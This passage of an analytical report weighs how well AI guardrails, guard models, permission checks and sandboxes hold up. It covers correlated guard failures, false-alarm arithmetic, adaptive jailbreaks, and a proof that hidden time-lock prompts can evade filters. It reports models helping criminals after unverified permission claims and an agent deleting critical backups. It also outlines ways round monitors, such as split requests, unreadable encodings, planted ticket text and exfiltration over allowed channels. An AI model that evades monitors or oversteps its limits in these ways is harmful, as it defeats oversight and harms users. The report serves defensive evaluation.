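The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. By the same calculation, two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Of the 59 dangerous actions that one judge missed, the patterns caught 52 and a second judge caught only 30. Using judges from different companies barely helped.

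Two guard models that read the same text are therefore likely to fail together, because when one classifies an action as harmless, the other tends to as well. Yang couldn't determine how much of this came from the models' similarity and how much from some actions being hard to judge. Either way, the second model adds less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

The result for mixed pairs is less certain. Yang's patterns weren't written for cloud administration and missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions there. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the mixed pairs' misses were about midway between independent and completely overlapping. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. The patterns also inspect the text of an action, which makes them a deterministic guardrail and not a permission check. A permission check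 ignores wording, so it should share even fewer failures with a guard model, but Yang didn't test one.

Some failures get past both a guardrail and a permission check. One is a permitted action that looks routine, such as sending the wrong file to a colleague. If both checks run in a single gateway, the agent's code can also bypass them by opening its own network connection.

Designers can make layers less likely to fail together by giving each one different evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-part guardrail for the company's coding assistant. One part scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions. The other evaluates the assistant's proposed actions using only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results from this second part so that planted text can't mislead it directly, and withholds the assistant's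 explanations so that they can't sway its decision toward approval.

Two learned guardrails can still complement each other. Anthropic's activation probe and external classifier, for instance, tended to miss different attacks. A deployer has to measure a pair of guardrails together to know whether they complement each other.

### A million exchanges and ten harmful ones

Each guardrail also raises false alarms, which can greatly outnumber real detections when harmful requests are rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calls overlooking this the base-rate fallacy.

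Suppose an application handles a million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, or between nine and ten a day. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it will also flag about 500 harmless exchanges, so only about 2% of its flags will be right. At 0.38%, it will flag about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and about 0.25% of its flags will be right. These rates are the shares of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 and 2025 classifiers refused, respectively, treated here as if every refusal had been a mistake.

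The formula for the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ is the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. When harm is rare, $f$ matters much more than $d$. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add half a detection a day, whereas halving a 0.05% false positive rate would remove 250 false alarms.

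The next table varies the assumptions. The 4% rate is roughly what some open guard models produce on ordinary traffic.

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Flags that are right, if 10 in a million are harmful | Flags that are right, if 1,000 in a million are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 2% | 66% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 4% | about 40,000 | 0.02% | 2.3% |

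Researchers have found the same problem in other kinds of checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of the references in papers were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. *PreAct-Bench* tested models as monitors for predicting unethical behaviour, assuming a base rate of 8%. No model kept its miss rate to 25% or less while getting at least 70% of its flags right.

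How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. If a person spends five minutes on each, 500 flags a day take about 42 hours, or five full-time reviewers, and 3,800 take about 40 reviewers. If a flag only triggers a second automated check, it adds little work. Flags in auto mode disrupt the user even less, because a blocked assistant usually finds another way to do the task.

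A second check can remove false alarms, but it also dismisses some correct alarms. The first stage of auto mode's action judge wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' assistants. A slower second stage, which reviews whatever the first one flags, cut the rate to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real cases in which the assistant had exceeded its instructions, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because the set is so small. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the judge had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

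Requiring both stages to flag an action therefore reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If either of two layers can block an exchange, fewer harmful exchanges get through, but the layers' false positive rates add up unless both flag the same harmless exchanges.

### What guardrails cost

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists the drawbacks of layering as complexity, delay, false positives and continuing investment, but gives no figures. Other sources report measurements for some of these.

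A small guard model adds little delay to a chat. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports tests on a single AI chip with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. At least 90% of checks finished within 100 milliseconds at every load tested, although the slowest 1% took longer once requests reached 30 a second. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) explains that a separate guard model has to process the whole conversation, so its delay and memory use grow with the conversation's length.

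Delays can be much longer for agents that act in several steps. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guardrails for robots on harmless tasks. One made the agent take about 20 times as long and another 15 times, while a version of Llama Guard didn't slow it down. False alarms also stopped robots from finishing their work. The agent completed 61.9% of the tasks without a guardrail, but 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless instructions.

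The price of a guardrail depends mostly on what it protects. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters. According to the vendor Wring, a text unit is 1,000 characters, and the service checks both the prompt and the response. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its European cloud lists a higher price, about €0.26. Model prices come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list for 2026.

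The table below assumes a prompt and a response of 2,000 characters each, at four characters per token. For the guard model, it also assumes a written policy of 1,000 tokens and a verdict of 200 tokens.

| Service | Cost of a million exchanges |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model | $19,250 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | $770 |
| AWS content filter at the 2024 US price | $600 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard model | $180 |

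The AWS filter would add about 3% to the cost of running Sol but 78% to the cost of running Luna. Filtering may therefore greatly increase the bill of a company that chose a cheap model to save money, unless it also uses a cheap guard model.

Over-blocking is often the largest drawback, and its rate varies widely. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard model blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries in real text traffic, and that two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. These rates are at least 70 times the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers. Part of the gap is probably because Anthropic's classifiers screen only for weapons-related material, while a general guard model has to cover many more topics.

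Guardrails wrongly flag specialist users' questions more often. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether a certain act would be a crime. Two classifiers that hadn't been tuned for the purpose wrongly flagged 36% and 90% of them. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had false positive rates of roughly 11% and 15% in two sets of finance tests. Researchers design such tests to be difficult, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary customer would experience. But many customers of a bank or law firm routinely ask similar questions. Changing the guard model may help, since *TRACE* (2026) found that the balance between misses and false alarms varied widely among 18 of them, with especially high false positive rates for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2.

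Guard models are also weaker outside English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, scoring how well each separated harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds, with 100 as perfect. The average score was five to six points lower outside English. Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6 on general prompts and from 88.1 to 77.2 on responses. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks with similar results. By contrast, a rule that stops an assistant from sending mail outside the company works equally well in every language.

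Guardrails also need continual upkeep. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes teams that look for new attacks, generate variations on them, retrain classifiers and rewrite the instructions for model-based checks. Google can change its deterministic rules faster, through configuration, and uses them for urgent fixes while it retrains the classifiers. AWS updates its customers' guardrails automatically but advises customers to keep testing them.

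That advice matters because upgrading the model behind a guardrail may greatly change how the guardrail performs. In Yang's study, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The testing conditions differed slightly, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

### What approvals and restrictions cost

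Existing controls have drawbacks besides their price. A sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and Anthropic found that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. Tight policies also block legitimate work, as shown by the tasks CaMeL failed to complete. Designers often deal with this by having the agent ask the user for permission, which works only if the user reads the request.

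Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

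In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Adding the testers' approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and it would have interrupted the user for every action.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so people might take more care with a real project. But real users also switch off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

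People do seem to pay attention to some approval requests. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference supports asking users about a few important decisions and letting code handle routine ones. Microsoft follows this approach in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but the user has to approve and send it.

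When reviewers approve actions without reading them, a guardrail that escalates doubtful cases can also look more effective than it is. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every case it referred to a person counted as caught, and 9.8% if those cases counted as missed. The true rate depends on how many of the referred cases reviewers catch, and with reviewers like Anthropic's testers it would be close to 9.8%.

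### False confidence, and when to add a layer

Some security engineers object that an extra layer can make an application less safe. A team that expects a filter to catch mistakes may test its agent less or give it wider access. Even while promoting its own guardrails, Oracle warns customers not to treat detection as a guarantee or assume that every call to a model goes through inspection.

Builders can easily overestimate how much a stack of safeguards will block. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and attacked them one at a time and together. The six safeguards other than the guard model let through 57% of the harmful requests when combined, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone and 47% estimated for the combination from the separate tests. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger member of each pair, so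 a builder would have paid for the weaker one without gaining any protection.

The stack also refused more harmless prompts than separate tests of its seven safeguards suggested, 83 of 100 rather than 60. No safeguard had refused the additional 23 on its own. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the user's text, so the others were assessing altered material. Vicuna is old and easily misled, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The finding that safeguards interfere with one another applies more generally, and a builder can detect such interference only by testing the complete system.

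Neither this study nor Yang's examined whether teams with guardrails relax their other controls. Anthropic has done so openly, by letting a classifier replace most approvals. That is an improvement for users who click through every prompt or have turned prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each request carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

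The objection is therefore strongest when a team grants more access because a guardrail is in place. The team can avoid this by setting permissions as if the guardrail didn't exist, then testing what an attacker could do with the guardrail switched off.

Whether another layer is worth adding depends on how many of the first layer's misses it catches and how many harmless exchanges it blocks. In the earlier example, a filter that catches 95% of 10 harmful exchanges a day misses one every two days. A second filter that independently caught 90% of those misses would stop 0.45 a day. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 500 harmless exchanges a day, or about 1,100 for each harmful one it stopped. If it caught only half of the misses, as Yang's second judge did, it would block about 2,000 for each harmful one. A provider might accept that to prevent someone from getting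 usable weapons instructions, but probably not to prevent an insult.

The second layer's accuracy is a poor guide to this decision. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, the pattern layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Removing a tool that no task needs is a much easier choice, since it blocks every attack that relies on the tool and raises no false alarms.

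## Whether filters hold against attackers who adapt

A filter that blocks 95% of the attacks in a test may block far fewer in use, because test prompts are fixed and a real attacker can change a refused request and send it again. The filter's value therefore depends on how much it slows down an attacker who keeps trying.

### General ways past a filter

Some attacks hide their meaning from the filter but not from the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that this can happen when a user and a capable model communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. A provider that upgrades its model therefore has to upgrade the filter too, or use a check that reads the model's activations.

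Other attacks split a request into parts that look harmless separately. Anthropic's exchange classifier can catch some of these because it checks the prompt and response together. But *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reports that criminals also split work across several sessions and files. Catching that requires keeping and reviewing an account's history, which costs more and intrudes on users' privacy.

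Attackers can also put instructions in a document or image that the filter never inspects. The designer has to list everything the model reads, and either send all of it through the filter or reduce the model's permissions while it reads anything unfiltered.

A guard model is usually a language model too, so text that misleads the guarded model may also mislead the guard. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that some families of attacks worked on many models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones. This overlap is another reason to give the guard different evidence from the model it protects, or to pair it with a different kind of check.

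An attacker who falsely claims that the work is authorised doesn't need to disguise the request, because neither the model nor the filter can verify the claim. The application has to check permission in a system that the conversation can't change, such as a register of approved customers.

### What criminals' chat logs contain

Cisco Talos studied prompt histories from attackers' computers that ran AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed these records online.

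Most of the time, the attackers claimed to own the equipment or to have permission to test it, and the models complied without asking for proof. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. In one case, a model objected to a bulk-mail operation, then dropped its objection after a single unverified claim. Another model began to resist only after it had built the basic attack tool.

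A better text filter might not have helped much, because honest security testers truthfully make the same claims of permission. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that most people who ask AI models for security help are defenders. A filter that blocked every claim of permission would mainly block defenders.

Convective, a consultancy that builds guardrails, recommends in *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* that the application require proof of authorisation before it offers a sensitive tool. This is practical for a company whose records show which customers have signed a testing contract, but much harder for the provider of a general coding assistant, which has no record of who owns which server. The provider can vet organisations in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos, but this excludes independent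 researchers who can't pass.

The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Talos gives no overall count of successful and refused requests, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't separate failures of safety training from failures of filters, and Cisco sells guardrails of its own. But the logs record actual crime, and they suggest that developers who test only against elaborate attacks are neglecting the simplest one.

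### Why blocking known phrases fails

David C warns against using a list of forbidden phrases, the easiest filter to build, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in an unlimited number of ways. The list matches only particular words, so a rephrased instruction can get past it and still mean the same thing to the model. A list can also block people who quote a forbidden phrase innocently, such as a trainer explaining the attack to colleagues.

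Blocking known attacks still has some value, because many attackers copy existing ones. When UK AISI's testers broke one leading system in ten minutes, they used a publicly known weakness. A filter that recognised it would have forced them to find something new. But a developer can't treat the number of known attacks a filter blocks as a measure of protection.

Guard models do better than phrase lists because they learn from examples and can recognise many rewordings. But they miss some, and a patient attacker can search for those.

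### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of attack prompts through a system and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the result of each attempt to improve the next one. The attacker can be a person or a program.

Static tests are cheap to run, and they allow a fair comparison because every system gets the same prompts. Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe one with 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a forbidden response 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These figures help rank the models, but an attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher than 1% chance of getting help from the best two.

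Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that vendors test guardrails on static sets of prompts written to beat other models, so a guardrail that stops them may never have faced an attack aimed at it. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition that collected over 600,000 attacks, and now sells security training and testing. He also reports that people in the industry complain that vendors rely heavily on tests in English, although translation is a well-known way to attack.

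He also argues that a claim to catch 99% of attacks is impossible to check, because the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 has about a million zeros. The size of that number doesn't by itself make the claim uncheckable. A random sample of attacks could give a good estimate of how many a filter misses, just as pollsters don't need to question every voter. But attackers look for the misses rather than choosing at random, and 1% of such an enormous number leaves plenty to find.

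CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to perform AgentDojo's tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. When they tried these attacks on office tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so the attackers hadn't needed detailed knowledge of each one.

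The experiment measured an agent's resistance, and the model is now two years old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current guardrails perform. But both tests used the same model, so the increase came from better attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that adaptive attacks also succeeded against guardrails and other defences far more often than the defences' original evaluations had suggested.

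Newer models also tend to do worse when the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, published in May 2026, compares single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. With multiple turns, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points each for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast. For three Amazon models, however, the multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than the single messages.

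Static tests can still expose a weak system. In a large static test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI used software to combine known jailbreak techniques into many different attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then calculated what an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain would cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone would cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

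The low prices are strong evidence of weakness, because a real attacker could do at least as well, but the $14,000 figure is weaker evidence of strength. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that he had not run the hardest possible test, which would have involved watching each refusal and adjusting. FAR.AI also says that its result doesn't certify a model as secure.

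### What repetition does to a low success rate

Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting past all the safeguards, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%, and it rises to over 99% after 500 attempts.

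Real attack attempts aren't independent. When CAISI repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance, every task would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so some tasks must have remained difficult even after many tries. Repeating a failed attack is therefore less productive than independent odds would suggest, although an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than those odds.

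The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. A provider can ban an account after suspicious requests, and UK AISI counts this among the safeguards that companies use. Let $b$ be the chance that a failed attempt leads the provider to ban the account. The chance that the account succeeds before it loses access is

$$a = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

The numerator is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the denominator is the chance that it either succeeds or leads to a ban. Suppose $p$ is still 1%. If one failed attempt in ten leads to a ban, each account has about a 9% chance of success, and the attacker needs about ten accounts to reach the same 63% chance of at least one success. If half of the failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance per account falls to 2%, and the attacker needs about 50 accounts.

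When accounts can be banned, attackers are limited by how many they can get. Fifty accounts are easy to get if each requires only an email address, but not if each requires a verified identity or an approved organisation.

The same arithmetic applies to honest users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a biologist who sends 2,000 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag. A provider that banned people after a single flag would lose many of its heaviest legitimate users. Providers therefore have to wait for a pattern of flags, which gives attackers more attempts. A specialist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones may also produce the same pattern.

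Time can also limit an attacker. If each serious attempt takes ten hours of skilled work, 100 attempts take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. A filter that raises the work per attempt from minutes to hours can therefore be useful even if its failure rate stays the same. Automation weakens this protection. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

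Neither limit works well for the email assistant. A stranger who sends malicious email has no account with the assistant's provider, so there is nothing to ban except an email address. The stranger learns less from each failure than a chatbot user does, because the assistant's responses go to someone else. But the stranger may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it before sending the first email.

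### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models will answer harmful prompts that no efficient outside filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages that nobody can read until a certain amount of computation has taken place. A standard version asks for

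$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret prime numbers, $r$ is a random number, and $t$ sets the difficulty. The term "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Without the primes, the only known way to find $s$ is to square $r$, keep the remainder, and repeat this $t$ times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If $n$ is 35, $r$ is 2 and $t$ is 5, the slow method gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and then 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can divide the exponent, 32, by 4 × 6 and keep the remainder, which is 8. $2^8$ is 256, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 35, so three squarings give the same answer as five. For a very large $t$, the shortcut saves almost all of the work.

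In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random digits to choose among plausible next words, so the attacker gives it these. The resulting prompt reads like any harmless one. The model can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that has much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

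This depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter can't inspect the model's internal workings while in use.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

The assumption about speed is realistic for most guard models, which deployers choose partly because they need little compute. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, because the deployer could use the filter to do the work. They also prove that if the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys, giving the filter more time than the model doesn't help, as long as the filter can't break the encryption.

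They also prove that a filter on a model's output can fail, even if it runs for longer than the model, when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complex business plan with damaging consequences. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Working weapons instructions have to make sense to the person using them, so an output filter often has something to detect, although a user may ask the model to disguise its answer.

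The main limitation is that Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to behave this way. They prove that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one, and they don't estimate how often real filters fail. They acknowledge that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed theoretical until a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. Their argument is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect filtering, but not to expect any particular filter to be useless.

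The theorem also doesn't rule out several defences. It assumes the filter can't read the model's internal numbers, but Anthropic's activation probe does. A slower review after the response could have time to solve the puzzle, which would be too late to block the answer but soon enough to ban the account. Permission checks are also unaffected, because they don't read the prompt.

Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so safety has to be part of the model. The theorem only partly supports this, because it shows that outside filters can't guarantee safety for every model, but not that training the model would succeed where filters fail.

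### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Schulhoff concludes that guardrails don't work and don't discourage attackers. In the live challenges he ran, people kept going until they got through, even if a guardrail slowed them somewhat. Anthropic's tests seem to show the opposite, with very few serious failures in thousands of hours of attacks, but the tests differed in what was being protected, who attacked and what counted as success.

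| Source | Domain | Attackers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty hunters, about 1,736 hours in total | One strategy that answers all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None, though one strategy answered at least six |
| UK AISI | Several, with times given for biological misuse | Government experts | One strategy that works on many harmful requests, with nearly the accuracy of an unguarded model | Found in every system tested |
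| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Weapons, explosives and cyberattacks | Software combining known techniques | One strategy that works on over three-quarters of requests in a domain | Found for two of four models |
| CAISI | Hijacking agents | Over 400 competitors, more than 250,000 attempts | A single successful hijack | Found for all 13 models |
| Cisco Talos | Cybercrime | Criminals | Help with the task at hand | Common, often after a plain claim of permission |

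How long a model resists jailbreaking depends heavily on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of UK AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gap to companies concentrating their effort on a few categories. That also explains why a company can publish impressive results just before people post embarrassing outputs from the same model online.

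Some categories are also easier to defend. UK AISI points out that a provider can block more when a subject has few harmless uses. Schulhoff agrees that weapons information is easier to protect than an agent, because a developer can tell a model never to discuss making a bomb but can't tell an email assistant never to send email. He and Anthropic therefore disagree less than his title suggests. He also accepts that very specific guardrails may be useful, although his example is a chatbot that mustn't discuss competitors.

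The evidence that attacks are taking longer is good but narrow. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and over seven hours for another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported similar effort in another field, where by May 2026 the institute's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A few hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user but not for a determined expert.

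Anthropic's own figures for time are harder to interpret. Against its oldest design, testers who found a strategy that got every question answered had spent 27 hours on average, by their own estimates. The only such strategy against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took only 30. These figures leave out the time spent by testers who failed. The total for all testers of the final system, about 1,736 hours, is a better measure of how hard that vulnerability was to find.

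Complicated jailbreaks may also reduce the accuracy of a model's answers less than Anthropic's earlier tests on science questions implied. A 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and colleagues found that frontier models lost little ability under sophisticated jailbreaks, according to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks also preserved most of the model's accuracy. Providers therefore shouldn't assume that a successful attacker will get poor answers.

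Schulhoff's evidence on deterrence comes from contestants trying to break guardrails, who had little reason to give up. A criminal can switch to another model. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the job with an uncensored one. A strong filter may therefore protect one company's model without preventing the harm, if another model is good enough for the task and easier to break. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still help by delaying the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. That delay lasts only until a poorly defended model becomes equally capable.

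Whether people consider a safeguard broken can depend on how they define a successful attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 was serious enough that Anthropic had to suspend the model for every user. Yet Anthropic says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work, and that several weaker models could produce the same demonstration. By that account, the attacker got past the filter without gaining any dangerous new ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter meant to fix the problem rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

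A filter that blocks most answers can still ruin a weapons project, but someone attacking an agent to get the private documents in a mailbox may need it to send only one email. For that kind of harm, it is reasonable to count a model as failing if a single attack succeeds. In CAISI's competition, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

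## What permissions and sandboxes fail to stop

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a filter, but repetition helps little against a permission check. Permissions and sandboxes most often fail because the rules allow a harmful action or because the action bypasses the code that enforces the rules.

### Harm that consists of text alone

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant that answers questions from the drug manual. It has read-only access, runs in a sandbox and can't call any other tool. If it states a dose ten times too high and a nurse administers it, the patient can be harmed even though every permission was set correctly.

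*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reviews the defences that OWASP recommends for the ten risks on its 2026 list. For six of them, the main defences are least privilege, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks where software uses the output. The other four are misinformation, supply chain attacks, poisoned data and runaway resource use. Engineers have older controls for much of the last three, such as checking where software came from and capping spending, so misinformation is probably the hardest of the ten for existing controls. A summariser can invent a passage without any permission or tool call, and the damage follows once a person or another program relies on it.

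An ordinary control can sometimes catch the error later. If the nurse has to enter the dose in a dispensing system, that system can reject anything above the safe maximum. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no such check.

A guard model trained on forbidden topics would probably miss the wrong dose too, because the topic is allowed and the wording is normal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, for misinformation, OWASP recommends basing answers on current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The gap left by permissions and sandboxes is a stronger argument for guardrails when the subject itself is dangerous, as with weapons instructions.

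### Permitted actions that the user did not intend

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent that must keep a database's disks less than 80% full. When the backup disk reaches 95%, the agent looks for old backups to delete. It finds a folder named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The agent's account has permission to delete them, and the command is valid. A policy that blocks changes outside maintenance hours wouldn't necessarily stop it, and a log would record the loss only afterwards.

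An engineer could have protected these files by making backups undeletable for a fixed period, which many storage services allow. The other example from He and Yu is easier to prevent. An agent responds to a connection timeout by opening a database to the whole internet, and an ordinary rule against public databases would block that whatever the agent's reason. Designers can therefore rule out many disastrous actions in advance. The harder cases are actions that are only sometimes right, such as restarting a server or deleting a customer's record.

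He and Yu propose a guardrail in which a panel of models reviews each change, and ordinary code carries it out only if enough of them approve. In a test based on 500 scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewing model. It added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where an operator would most need help. The design also relies partly on models from different families, but Yang found that judges from different companies often missed the same dangerous actions.

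An attacker can exploit the same gap. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an article from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes OWASP's example of a confused deputy. Someone plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and an employee's AI assistant acts on it with the employee's access. Each permission seems reasonable on its own, since the public needs to send tickets, the employee needs the database, and the assistant works for the employee. The designer can block the assistant from the database while it reads tickets, but then it can't look up the customer who wrote one.

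### Data leaving through an allowed channel

Many companies let a coding agent connect to a public code-hosting site so the agent can download libraries. An attacker can open an account on the same site. If the network rule permits the whole site, an agent that follows a planted instruction can send private code to the attacker's account over an approved connection.

A narrower rule may help, such as routing the traffic through a server that blocks uploads or permits them only to the company's own account. This works when the channel has a regular structure that code can inspect. It works less well for email to customers, because the body of a message might contain another customer's details.

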